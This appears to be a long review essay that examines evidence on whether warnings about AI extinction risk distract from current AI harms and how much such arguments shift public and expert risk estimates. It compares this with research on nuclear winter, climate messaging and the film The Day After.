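These effects are larger than those in the headline experiments. A change of 0.80 covers about 13% of a seven-point scale, compared with 7% for the 0.28-point rise in Hoes and Gilardi's first study. One likely reason is that an article is longer than a headline. In an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues reported in 2021, support for developing AI was 55% among people who read a single sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity", and 58% among people who did not read it. Another is that the questions closely followed the article,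 for example by asking people whether AI will be bad for education just after they had read that it will.

The comparison with the control group is also flawed. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so this rule removed people only from the other two groups. After this and other exclusions, the control group had 1,330 people, compared with 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. People who skim probably differ from people who read to the end, so the groups may no longer have been alike. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem, and their expectations about AI's effects on daily life differ by 1.2 points, which is a large gap.

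None of this shows that extinction news has a large effect. The negative article was mainly about surveillance, unfeeling robots, mistakes and schools, and the survey had no question about extinction. But the evidence does suggest that Hoes and Gilardi's results don't reliably predict how a long magazine feature might affect fear of extinction or concern about other harms. Experiments with detailed arguments for extinction risk address part of that question.

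### Could institutions be distracted even if readers are not?

Most critics care more about what governments do than about what survey respondents think. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" in the British government's AI Safety Summit and the G7's talks on AI. They argue that both gave priority to speculative catastrophes over documented harms, many of which fall on marginalised groups. They identified 14 kinds of harm in a review of 167 papers. The review is good evidence that these harms deserve attention, but it did not measure how much attention officials gave them, or would have given them if nobody had mentioned extinction.

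Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give more specific examples. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction, became chair of a Commission working group on rules for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. These cases show that the warnings reached people in power, but the warnings were a distraction only if they also displaced other issues.

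In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six colleagues try to spell out how that would work. On their reconstruction, critics believe that talk of extinction has four effects:

- Hype about AI grows, and so does investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and call for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public debate towards future risks.
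- Politicians write laws about future AI.

The critics' argument also depends on the claim that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone if it had happened.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have drawn in both the investors and the people worried about extinction. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Against the claim that companies steer debate towards the future, Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google publicly called its image generator's biased output unacceptable and took the feature offline. This is a weak rebuttal,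 because a company can apologise for a fault in one product and still prefer to talk to a parliamentary committee about superintelligence.

The evidence on legislation is stronger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, arguing in part that it focused on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

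Both sides therefore cite SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues treat it as an example of extinction talk shaping policy, while Swoboda and colleagues argue that its veto shows politicians can resist that talk. Neither reading settles the matter, because a failed bill can still take up months of hearings and lobbying, and nobody has shown that legislators would have spent those months on algorithmic bias instead.

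Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, while one worried about extinction might think that a waste of effort. One of the seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They mostly argue that critics have not proved causation, which does not show that the critics' claim is false.

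Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, so their experiments can't settle whether news about AI extinction changes officials' priorities. Officials may respond to party leaders, donors or expert advisers, whom that sample doesn't represent. Public concern could also shift without affecting officials. For example, a regulator with a legal duty to investigate bias would still have to do so if voters became less worried about it.

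### Where attention has gone since 2023

In a 2023 essay, Blake Richards and three co-authors gave the most explicit account of how institutions might become distracted. They argued that institutions have finite attention and that people copy one another in deciding what to attend to, so a whole society can fixate on one subject. But their argument doesn't establish which subjects would get less attention. Discussion of extinction could draw attention away from biased software or from something unrelated to AI, or it could make people more interested in AI's dangers generally.

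Swoboda and colleagues rely here on a late 2023 analysis of Google searches, grants and new policies. The analyst estimated how searches for 14 topics changed when searches about existential risk rose, after accounting for general interest in AI. Most topics, including lethal autonomous weapons, showed no clear relationship. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. Searches rose by 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and by 0.4 for the linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the industry.

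These estimates are fragile, as the analyst admits. They are valid only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, but a lawsuit or a new chatbot could easily have done so. They also don't measure what people thought after searching.

Funding for work on AI's current harms did not appear to fall. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for this work. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so any shift in their priorities might not have shown by then.

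The British summit, held the same month, is the critics' best example. Three of its four discussions of risk covered topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to address harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues compare this with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. The comparison is reasonable if others are working on the remaining harms. Critics doubt that they are, and the summit alone doesn't settle the disagreement.

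In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
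| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk was a minor theme even among articles about AI's dangers. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), and no region's figure exceeded 9.0%. People following AI news in these years would have read far more about jobs, fakes and privacy than about extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage with academic research and likewise finds that journalists give more weight to tangible social harms, and that misinformation is more prominent in the news than in the research.

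Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort the articles, and it made a fair number of mistakes, although they dropped the categories on which it did worst. Because of paywalls and dead links, their sample excludes most of the articles they found. Their figures are also averages over almost three years, which could hide a few weeks in spring 2023 when extinction dominated the front pages. Even so, the categories are so far apart that such errors are unlikely to reverse their order.

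*From Paperclips to Bombs* analysed posts on LessWrong, a forum whose members have worried about AI extinction for many years, and found a strong shift towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most people who posted wrote about the whole range of dangers, so the shift did not come from one camp replacing another. If taking extinction seriously crowded out other concerns, such a shift would be especially surprising on this forum.

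Optimism about AI may be the main thing drawing legislators' attention away from its current harms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where ten of the sixteen witnesses represented industry. It argues that promises about curing cancer and solving climate change sidelined current harms, and that senators largely accepted those promises. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in reports from AI committees in 18 US states. The reports consistently stressed benefits over risks, and discussed risks only briefly and vaguely.

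## Do arguments for AI extinction risk change people's estimates?

Some researchers have given people arguments that AI could cause human extinction, in anything from a few sentences to an hour-long public event, and asked them before and afterwards how likely extinction is. Average estimates usually rise, though often not by much. In the two studies that counted how many people changed their estimates, more than 60% gave the same answer both times.

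AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes polls in which about 570 Americans each read one short argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave AI researchers and engineers one of four readings each. The table compares these with the two before-and-after studies by the Existential Risk Observatory and by Kestin and Soares.

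| Study | Participants | What they read or heard | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 500 Americans in the main round | One short argument | An irrelevant argument | 20% went up, 15% went down; average up about 1.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch | One article or video | None | Average up from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Field | 111 AI experts | One of three warnings about technology | A news article about AI that left out extinction | No significant change |
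| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard book event | About an hour of talk and discussion | None | Median up from 50% to 70%; average up from 50.5% to 56.9% |

The median makes the Harvard result look the most dramatic. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so a few people changing their minds can move it by a whole range, or 20 points. The average rose by only 6.4 points, about the same as the 6.8 points in the Observatory's study.

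### The argument about music

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out each argument in a few lines. The second-species argument is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so an AI better than humans at both would dominate humans. Another is that AI could speed up events until people no longer have time to make meaningful choices.

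Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate. About 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, assuming all 500 people in the main round answered twice. If each change were equally likely to be up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates.

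An eleventh argument was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only about AI contributing to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. Perhaps they agreed that AI would change music and ignored whether this threatened anyone.

The control also ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, so two of the real arguments did worse. But with the participants spread evenly, only about 45 people read each argument and about 16 of them changed their answer, so luck could account for much of the ranking. Arguments about human activity getting out of hand, including the use of AI to develop catastrophic tools, ranked above those about AI as a new species or agent, though that difference is also uncertain.

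In the first, much smaller round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Under the one about a second species, for example, it noted that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on balance.

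People were not randomly assigned to the rounds, so something else may have differed between them. But the reversal is plausible, because a reader who sees an argument followed by an objection reads the objection last. At Harvard, Kestin raised counterarguments with Soares during a 35-minute conversation. One was that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Estimates rose anyway, perhaps because Soares could reply. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which would help to show whether it matters which side people read last.

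The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners rely on it heavily. Participants read that experts often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at, for example, 0.4% to 5%. Before reading anything, participants had given an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so anyone who trusted the experts had a good reason to lower their estimate, as the same reader pointed out. The 2023 extinction statement contains no probability, so this result doesn't show that the statement would fail to persuade people.

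### Why did some studies find larger rises?

Demand effects (pressure to give the expected answer) could have contributed to the rises in the Observatory's study and at Harvard, since neither had a control group. But AI Impacts also asked for estimates before and after a warning, and the average rose by only about 1.3 points. Asking before and after a warning doesn't seem to be enough to produce a rise of 6 or 7 points online. Demand effects may be stronger in a lecture hall, where the audience has just spent an hour with the speaker.

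Kestin and Soares argue that attendees really changed their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. This is weak evidence, since a person who wanted to please the speaker could raise both answers. Soares also co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book the event was about, so he had an interest in the result.

Familiarity with the subject seems to have made a difference at Harvard. The table omits the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

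| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up. However, attendees reported their familiarity with the subject only afterwards. Someone surprised by the talk might have decided they had known little, which would create part of this pattern. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

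The Existential Risk Observatory collected its first data in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. When it asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, about 7% mentioned AI. In an April 2023 follow-up with 350 Americans and seven articles and videos, 12% did so before reading or watching anything. This greater awareness did not seem to make people harder to persuade. The average rises in the follow-up were no smaller than in the first study, ranging from about 4 to 11 points depending on the item, though a few months may have been too short for familiarity to matter.

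This explanation fits Field's experts less well. Many knew little about AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Yet none of the readings significantly changed their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

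Field suggests that experts may be sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, since those who knew least about it were the least worried. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement above was only 0.23, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also suggests that experts have settled into seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent, and that a short reading won't change this.

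The study was also too small to rule out a fairly large effect. Participants read a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article for comparison. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 per reading. Comparing two groups of that size after the reading would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Taking people's earlier answers into account might lower that to 0.6, still three times a typical small effect. Field did see a slight shift towards concern.

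AI Impacts may have found the smallest rise because its arguments take less than a minute to read. In the Observatory's studies, longer articles tended to have more effect, with some exceptions. But an hour at Harvard raised the average no more than a single article or video did in the Observatory's first study. Most of the Harvard audience already knew a fair amount about the subject, which may have offset the effect of the extra time. The 15 people who had heard only a little about it moved by 12 points.

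The source may matter too, but the evidence is thin. The Observatory credited the success of some items to trusted media outlets. Yet in its follow-up, two essays in *Time* had very different effects. One by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, raised estimates by about 11 points, the largest rise, while one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy raised them by about 4, one of the two smallest. A Fox News video raised estimates by about as much as an article from *The Economist*, although participants trusted Fox News less. Only 50 people saw each item, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

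Selection explains the Harvard audience's high initial concern better than it explains the rise. People who go to an evening event about a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement before the event. But only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. If people who disliked the talk left early or skipped the second survey, the measured rise would be too large. In Field's study, about 90% of the people invited did not take part.

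The answer format affects how often people appear to change their minds. A slider makes it hard to repeat an earlier answer exactly, and AI Impacts found that people who used one both raised and lowered their estimates more often. The Harvard study recorded answers in ranges, so a move from 41% to 59% counted as no change, while one from 59% to 61% counted as a 20-point rise. These errors should partly cancel out in an average, but they make it hard to compare across studies the share of people who changed their estimates.

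About 35% of people changed their answer after reading a few lines in the AI Impacts poll, similar to the 39% who did after an hour at Harvard. But 83% of those who changed their answer at Harvard raised their estimate, compared with about 57% in the poll. Some people in the poll probably just failed to repeat a number they had never thought about much.

### Randomised tests of longer texts

Experiments with a comparison group give better evidence that longer texts can change opinions. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI risk. All three explained how future AI could cause a catastrophe. One focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

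The frightening article raised the perceived risk of extinction most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the frightening article gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating. Johanna also asked how likely an existential catastrophe was within five and ten years, and found the same pattern.

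The articles ranked differently in their effects on support for policy. All three raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, even though readers found it less credible.

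This is the most direct evidence that an article can raise people's estimates of extinction risk, but each tone had only one article, so some other feature of the text could explain the differences between them. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

A more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), used longer readings. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Most participants read neutral texts about language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-sounding language. Another group, 97 people after exclusions, read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms, to check that a single reading could change views at all.

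The alarming excerpts changed people's views substantially, while human-sounding language had little or no effect. Hou and colleagues included a set of questions about losing control, such as whether humans might become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI, but they did not ask for a probability of extinction. They mostly used different questions before and after the reading, so people could not repeat an earlier answer. They also tested comprehension after each article and excluded anyone who got more than two of the nine questions wrong, which removed only three people from the alarming group.

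These participants read more carefully than most people read the news. They received $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, and they knew they would be tested. The experiment is good evidence that several warnings can change the opinions of people who absorb them, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of skimming one on a phone.

In a 2025 pilot study, Wilson used a shorter text, a three-minute explainer on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Afterwards, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Asking people whether they have changed their minds is less reliable than comparing their answers with those of people who read something else, because readers may overstate a text's effect to be polite or because it is fresh in their minds.

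People could raise their own objections in a conversation with a chatbot and get replies. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), some participants discussed an unrelated topic with the AI, such as cats versus dogs, and others received a single tailored message instead of a conversation.

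The same design would suit extinction risk well. The chat about pets would show how much estimates change just because people are asked twice, and the single message would show whether a back-and-forth conversation matters. No randomised experiment of this kind on AI extinction seems to have been published. The results for conspiracy theories may not carry over, because a chatbot can use evidence to correct a false claim about a past event but has no comparable facts about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

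### Months of argument

Months of discussion changed few participants' minds in a 2022 forecasting tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. From June to October, specialists in existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. They could earn money for being persuasive. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster.

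Participants later offered some mundane explanations. They debated in comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. Many of the notes they had to read were hastily written. One person spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and gradually lost motivation. Being on a team may also have made people more stubborn.

The Forecasting Research Institute later had forecasters who were worried about AI discuss their disagreement at length with others who were sceptical. Neither side moved substantially towards the other, and their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points. The forecasters also looked for future events that might bring their estimates closer, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

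Most of these forecasters had thought about the question beforehand and knew the main arguments, like the people at Harvard who had already heard a lot. The estimates of people who have never considered the question could change more. The tournament also presented arguments on both sides, whereas the articles in the other studies mostly presented one side.

### Is a stated probability a belief?

The way researchers ask the question can change people's estimates far more than any argument tested so far. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to give the chance as "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

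The follow-up also gave examples, including a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. These may have drawn people towards tiny numbers, so the survey can't separate their effect from the format's. People may also treat percentages as running from 1 to 99, so that 2% feels like "almost impossible". Either way, many respondents seem to have had a rough sense that extinction was unlikely and relied on the question to suggest a number.

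*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reviews the related finding that people generally see a risk as larger when they read it as "1 in 20" than as "5%". This could help explain the follow-up. If "1 in 1,000" sounds alarmingly high, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will choose a much smaller chance.

Smaller changes in format also affect people's estimates. AI Impacts found that people gave substantially lower starting estimates when they chose from buttons than when they used a slider or a text box. Two of the buttons were for "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. In an earlier American poll by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. A news story could accurately report either figure as the typical answer, but readers would get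 a very different impression depending on which it used.

Experts' estimates also vary with how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each researcher one of three similar questions. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The median was 10% among researchers asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, even though this is only one way AI advances could cause it. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording apparently brought different considerations to mind.

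All this makes it doubtful that most people have a definite probability in mind for an argument to adjust. One participant in the AI Impacts polls rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Even at Harvard, where most of the audience knew the subject, average confidence before the event was 2.72 on a five-point scale. It is also hard to believe that half the public really expects at least an 11% chance of catastrophe, since few people act as though they do.

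The answers still carry some information. In the forecasting tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that the numbers partly reflect a stable outlook on danger. A randomised experiment can also detect an effect, because both groups answer in the same format. The size of that effect in percentage points is less informative, because six points on a slider might be a fraction of a point on a scale that invites answers like one in a million.

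Researchers could measure how stable these beliefs are by asking people for an estimate and asking again a few weeks later, without giving them anything to read in between. Half of them would switch from percentages to "1 in X" the second time. A stable estimate may still be inaccurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about existential risk than the rest.

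## Does information change views on other dangers that are hard to imagine?

Reading about AI extinction usually changes people's answers modestly, and sometimes not at all. This may be specific to AI, or people may respond weakly to any disaster that has never happened. Researchers have run similar experiments on human extinction in general, nuclear winter and climate change, and dozens of studies followed a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Most of the effects were also small, and some messages improved one outcome while making another worse.

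### Losing most people and losing everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the second difference was bigger, because only a war that kills everyone would also prevent future generations from existing.

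Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of this with 1,251 British and 855 American participants. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of the world's population, and one that killed everyone. The cause of the catastrophe was not stated. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The step from 80% to 100% involves only a quarter as many deaths, so anyone who chose it presumably saw something bad about extinction beyond the number of people killed.

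In the plain version, only about a fifth chose it. Other participants, assigned at random, answered altered versions.

| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Plain, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a utopian future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

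The reminder asked people to consider the long-term consequences. It added that humanity could recover from losing most of its members but would have no future if everyone died. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally concentrate on the victims and neglect the future. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably feel less for dying zebras. The sterility version also supports it in Britain, but the difference in the United States was not quite statistically significant.

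Few texts about AI have changed answers this much. But the reminder almost gave the answer away, because it included the main reason for choosing one of only two options. It also included a fact missing from the plain version, that civilisation could recover from losing 80% of people. Someone who had assumed it never could had little reason to see extinction as much worse, and may have changed their answer after learning this.

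Leaving out people who gave an unexpected ranking could also have distorted the comparison, because slightly more people gave one after the reminder. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the share of all British participants who found extinction uniquely bad still rose from 19% to 39%.

People can decide that extinction is worse than they thought without wanting governments to do more about it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve to be society's highest priority. Half had first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because it made the larger stakes obvious.

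Yet thinking about the city had no clear effect on what people wanted to prioritise. Participants weighed work on extinction against health care, education and three other issues on a scale from −3 to 3, where higher numbers meant a stronger preference for work on extinction. The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 among those who had thought about the city. That difference is compatible with no effect, or with a rise of up to about 0.3.

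In another experiment, 568 Americans either took a 10–15 minute lesson on multiplying a disaster's probability by the harm it would do, or went straight to the questions. Coleman and colleagues expected the lesson to make extinction seem more important. It did not change people's priorities, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among those who took the lesson and 12% among those who did not. Practice with probabilities may have made people more cautious about giving high estimates.

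The control groups in Coleman and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities are relatively fixed. On the same scale, the second experiment's control group averaged −0.68, more than a point lower than the first's. The experiments had separate participants and different preceding questions, so the cause is unclear, but it seems to have had a far larger effect than thinking about a city. Answers also depended on the question format. In one of their surveys, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society, but when other Americans ranked eight issues, it came sixth, just behind law and order.

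### A minute on nuclear winter

A large nuclear war could throw enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail and billions of people to starve. Scientists call this nuclear winter and disagree about how severe it would be.

Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Half answered questions about nuclear war and then saw two infographics for a minute. One explained nuclear winter, and the other showed its possible scale, using a 2022 paper's estimate that a full war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. The control group skipped this part.

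Everyone then read two invented news stories in which Russia responds to a Ukrainian missile attack by detonating three nuclear weapons in Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. They rated their support for several responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

Support for a nuclear strike was 21% in both countries without the infographics. With them, it was 18% in Britain and 17% in the United States, a drop of three or four percentage points. Ingram describes these as falls of 13% and 16%, which sound larger because they are relative to the small group who supported a strike without the infographics.

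Ingram says the results are statistically significant, but based on the published counts, neither country's result is significant on its own. A standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.15 for Britain and 0.08 for the United States. Combining the countries gives about 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop in support of roughly half a point to 6 points. The infographics probably reduced support, but the effect could be anywhere from trivial to moderate.

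The report's summary emphasises a much larger fall in support for a strike, of about a third, among people who voted for the parties then in government. Support fell from 33% to 22% among British Conservatives and from 25% to 16% among American Democrats. The Conservative figures come from only about 235 people. The Democratic fall is harder to attribute to chance, but it accounts for the whole American result. Among all other Americans, 62 people supported a strike without the infographics and 65 with them. It is odd that a fact about famine would persuade only Democrats, and a larger study might not find the same pattern.

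It is also uncertain whether the infographics caused the fall. Ingram had just asked the same people how they expected most victims of a nuclear war to die, and that question alone might put someone off a nuclear strike. Ingram also asked everyone how much the risk of killing civilians abroad or causing a global famine had influenced their answers. A difference between the groups on this question would have helped show that the infographics worked as intended, but the report doesn't give the results.

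### Eleven ways to talk about climate change

The largest comparison of messages about a global danger comes from climate research. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

One intervention tried to make climate change feel closer. Participants read about recent disasters in their own region, picked out the parts of life that climate change affects, and wrote about what it would do to their family and community. A second tried to frighten people by warning of "terrors" within the lifetime of today's young adults. In a third, people wrote a letter for a child they knew to read in 2055, describing what they had done to protect the planet. The others included a statement that 99% of climate scientists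 agree that humans are warming the Earth, and an appeal to patriotism.

The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a dull task. The researchers paid for one tree per page of 60 numbers that a participant searched for a certain pattern of digits, up to eight pages.

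| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (0–100) | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3 points |
| Policy support (0–100) | Letter to a child | +2.6 points |
| Willingness to share the post | Frightening message | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No increase; several interventions reduced it |

The best climate results for belief and policy, at about 2% of the scale, are smaller than some of the AI results. The clearest effect in Hoes and Gilardi's first study was about 7% of the scale. Belief in climate change had less room to rise because it already averaged about 86 out of 100. Many people had also heard the arguments about climate change for years, whereas opinions about AI are newer.

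The three interventions that each worked best on some other outcome all reduced tree planting. The frightening message had the most mixed results. It made people more willing to share the post, including many who doubted climate change, but it lowered doubters' support for climate policies. That last finding is less certain than the others because Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated people's initial beliefs with a statistical model instead of asking about them beforehand.

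Lack of time may explain some of the fall in tree planting. The control group could finish its passage in ten seconds, while the interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest. People who had just written a letter may have wanted to finish the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but some of the reductions remained. The adjustment is only a rough guide, since people who linger over a text probably differ from those who rush through it.

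Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that frightening messages make individual action seem futile. After reading about drowned cities, a person might doubt that planting one tree would help. Another explanation is that people felt they had done their part by supporting a policy or sharing a post. This fits the data less well, because within every group, people who did those things tended to plant more trees.

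The closeness intervention worked, but it also gave people new facts and had them write about their own lives. Closeness may not have caused the effect, so the result doesn't clearly support the theory that people are unmoved by distant dangers.

### A film that 100 million people watched

*The Day After* showed ordinary people in the American Midwest living through a nuclear attack and its aftermath. About 100 million people watched it on 20 November 1983, according to Overpeck (2012) in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, and supporters of President Reagan's policies feared it would turn the public against them.

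Neither side's expectations came true. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed Americans by telephone on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, just before and just after it aired. Views on arms and nuclear war stayed much the same. The one surprise was that Reagan benefited, as presidents often do when the public rallies behind them in a crisis.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found more change when they surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more, considered themselves less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive it. They also felt less able to prevent a war through political action, but more of them said they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

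Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reports that more than a dozen studies looked for an effect of the film on opinions about nuclear policy and found none. The film did make people more pessimistic about medical care, food supplies and the chances of rebuilding the country. People also thought about nuclear war more often, but this faded after several weeks. Some called antinuclear groups, mostly for information, but the White House did not receive a flood of letters. Fiske also reports essentially no effect on how likely people thought a war was or on their sense of political influence, while Schofield and Pavelchak list effects on both.

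The timing of the surveys may explain part of the disagreement. The film was controversial for weeks before anyone saw it, and people who never watched it changed many of their answers too. A survey on the evening of the broadcast would miss any change that the publicity had already caused. Schofield and Pavelchak's earlier survey could pick up more of that change but not separate the film's effect from the publicity's. Comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't reliably separate them either, because nobody assigned people at random to watch.

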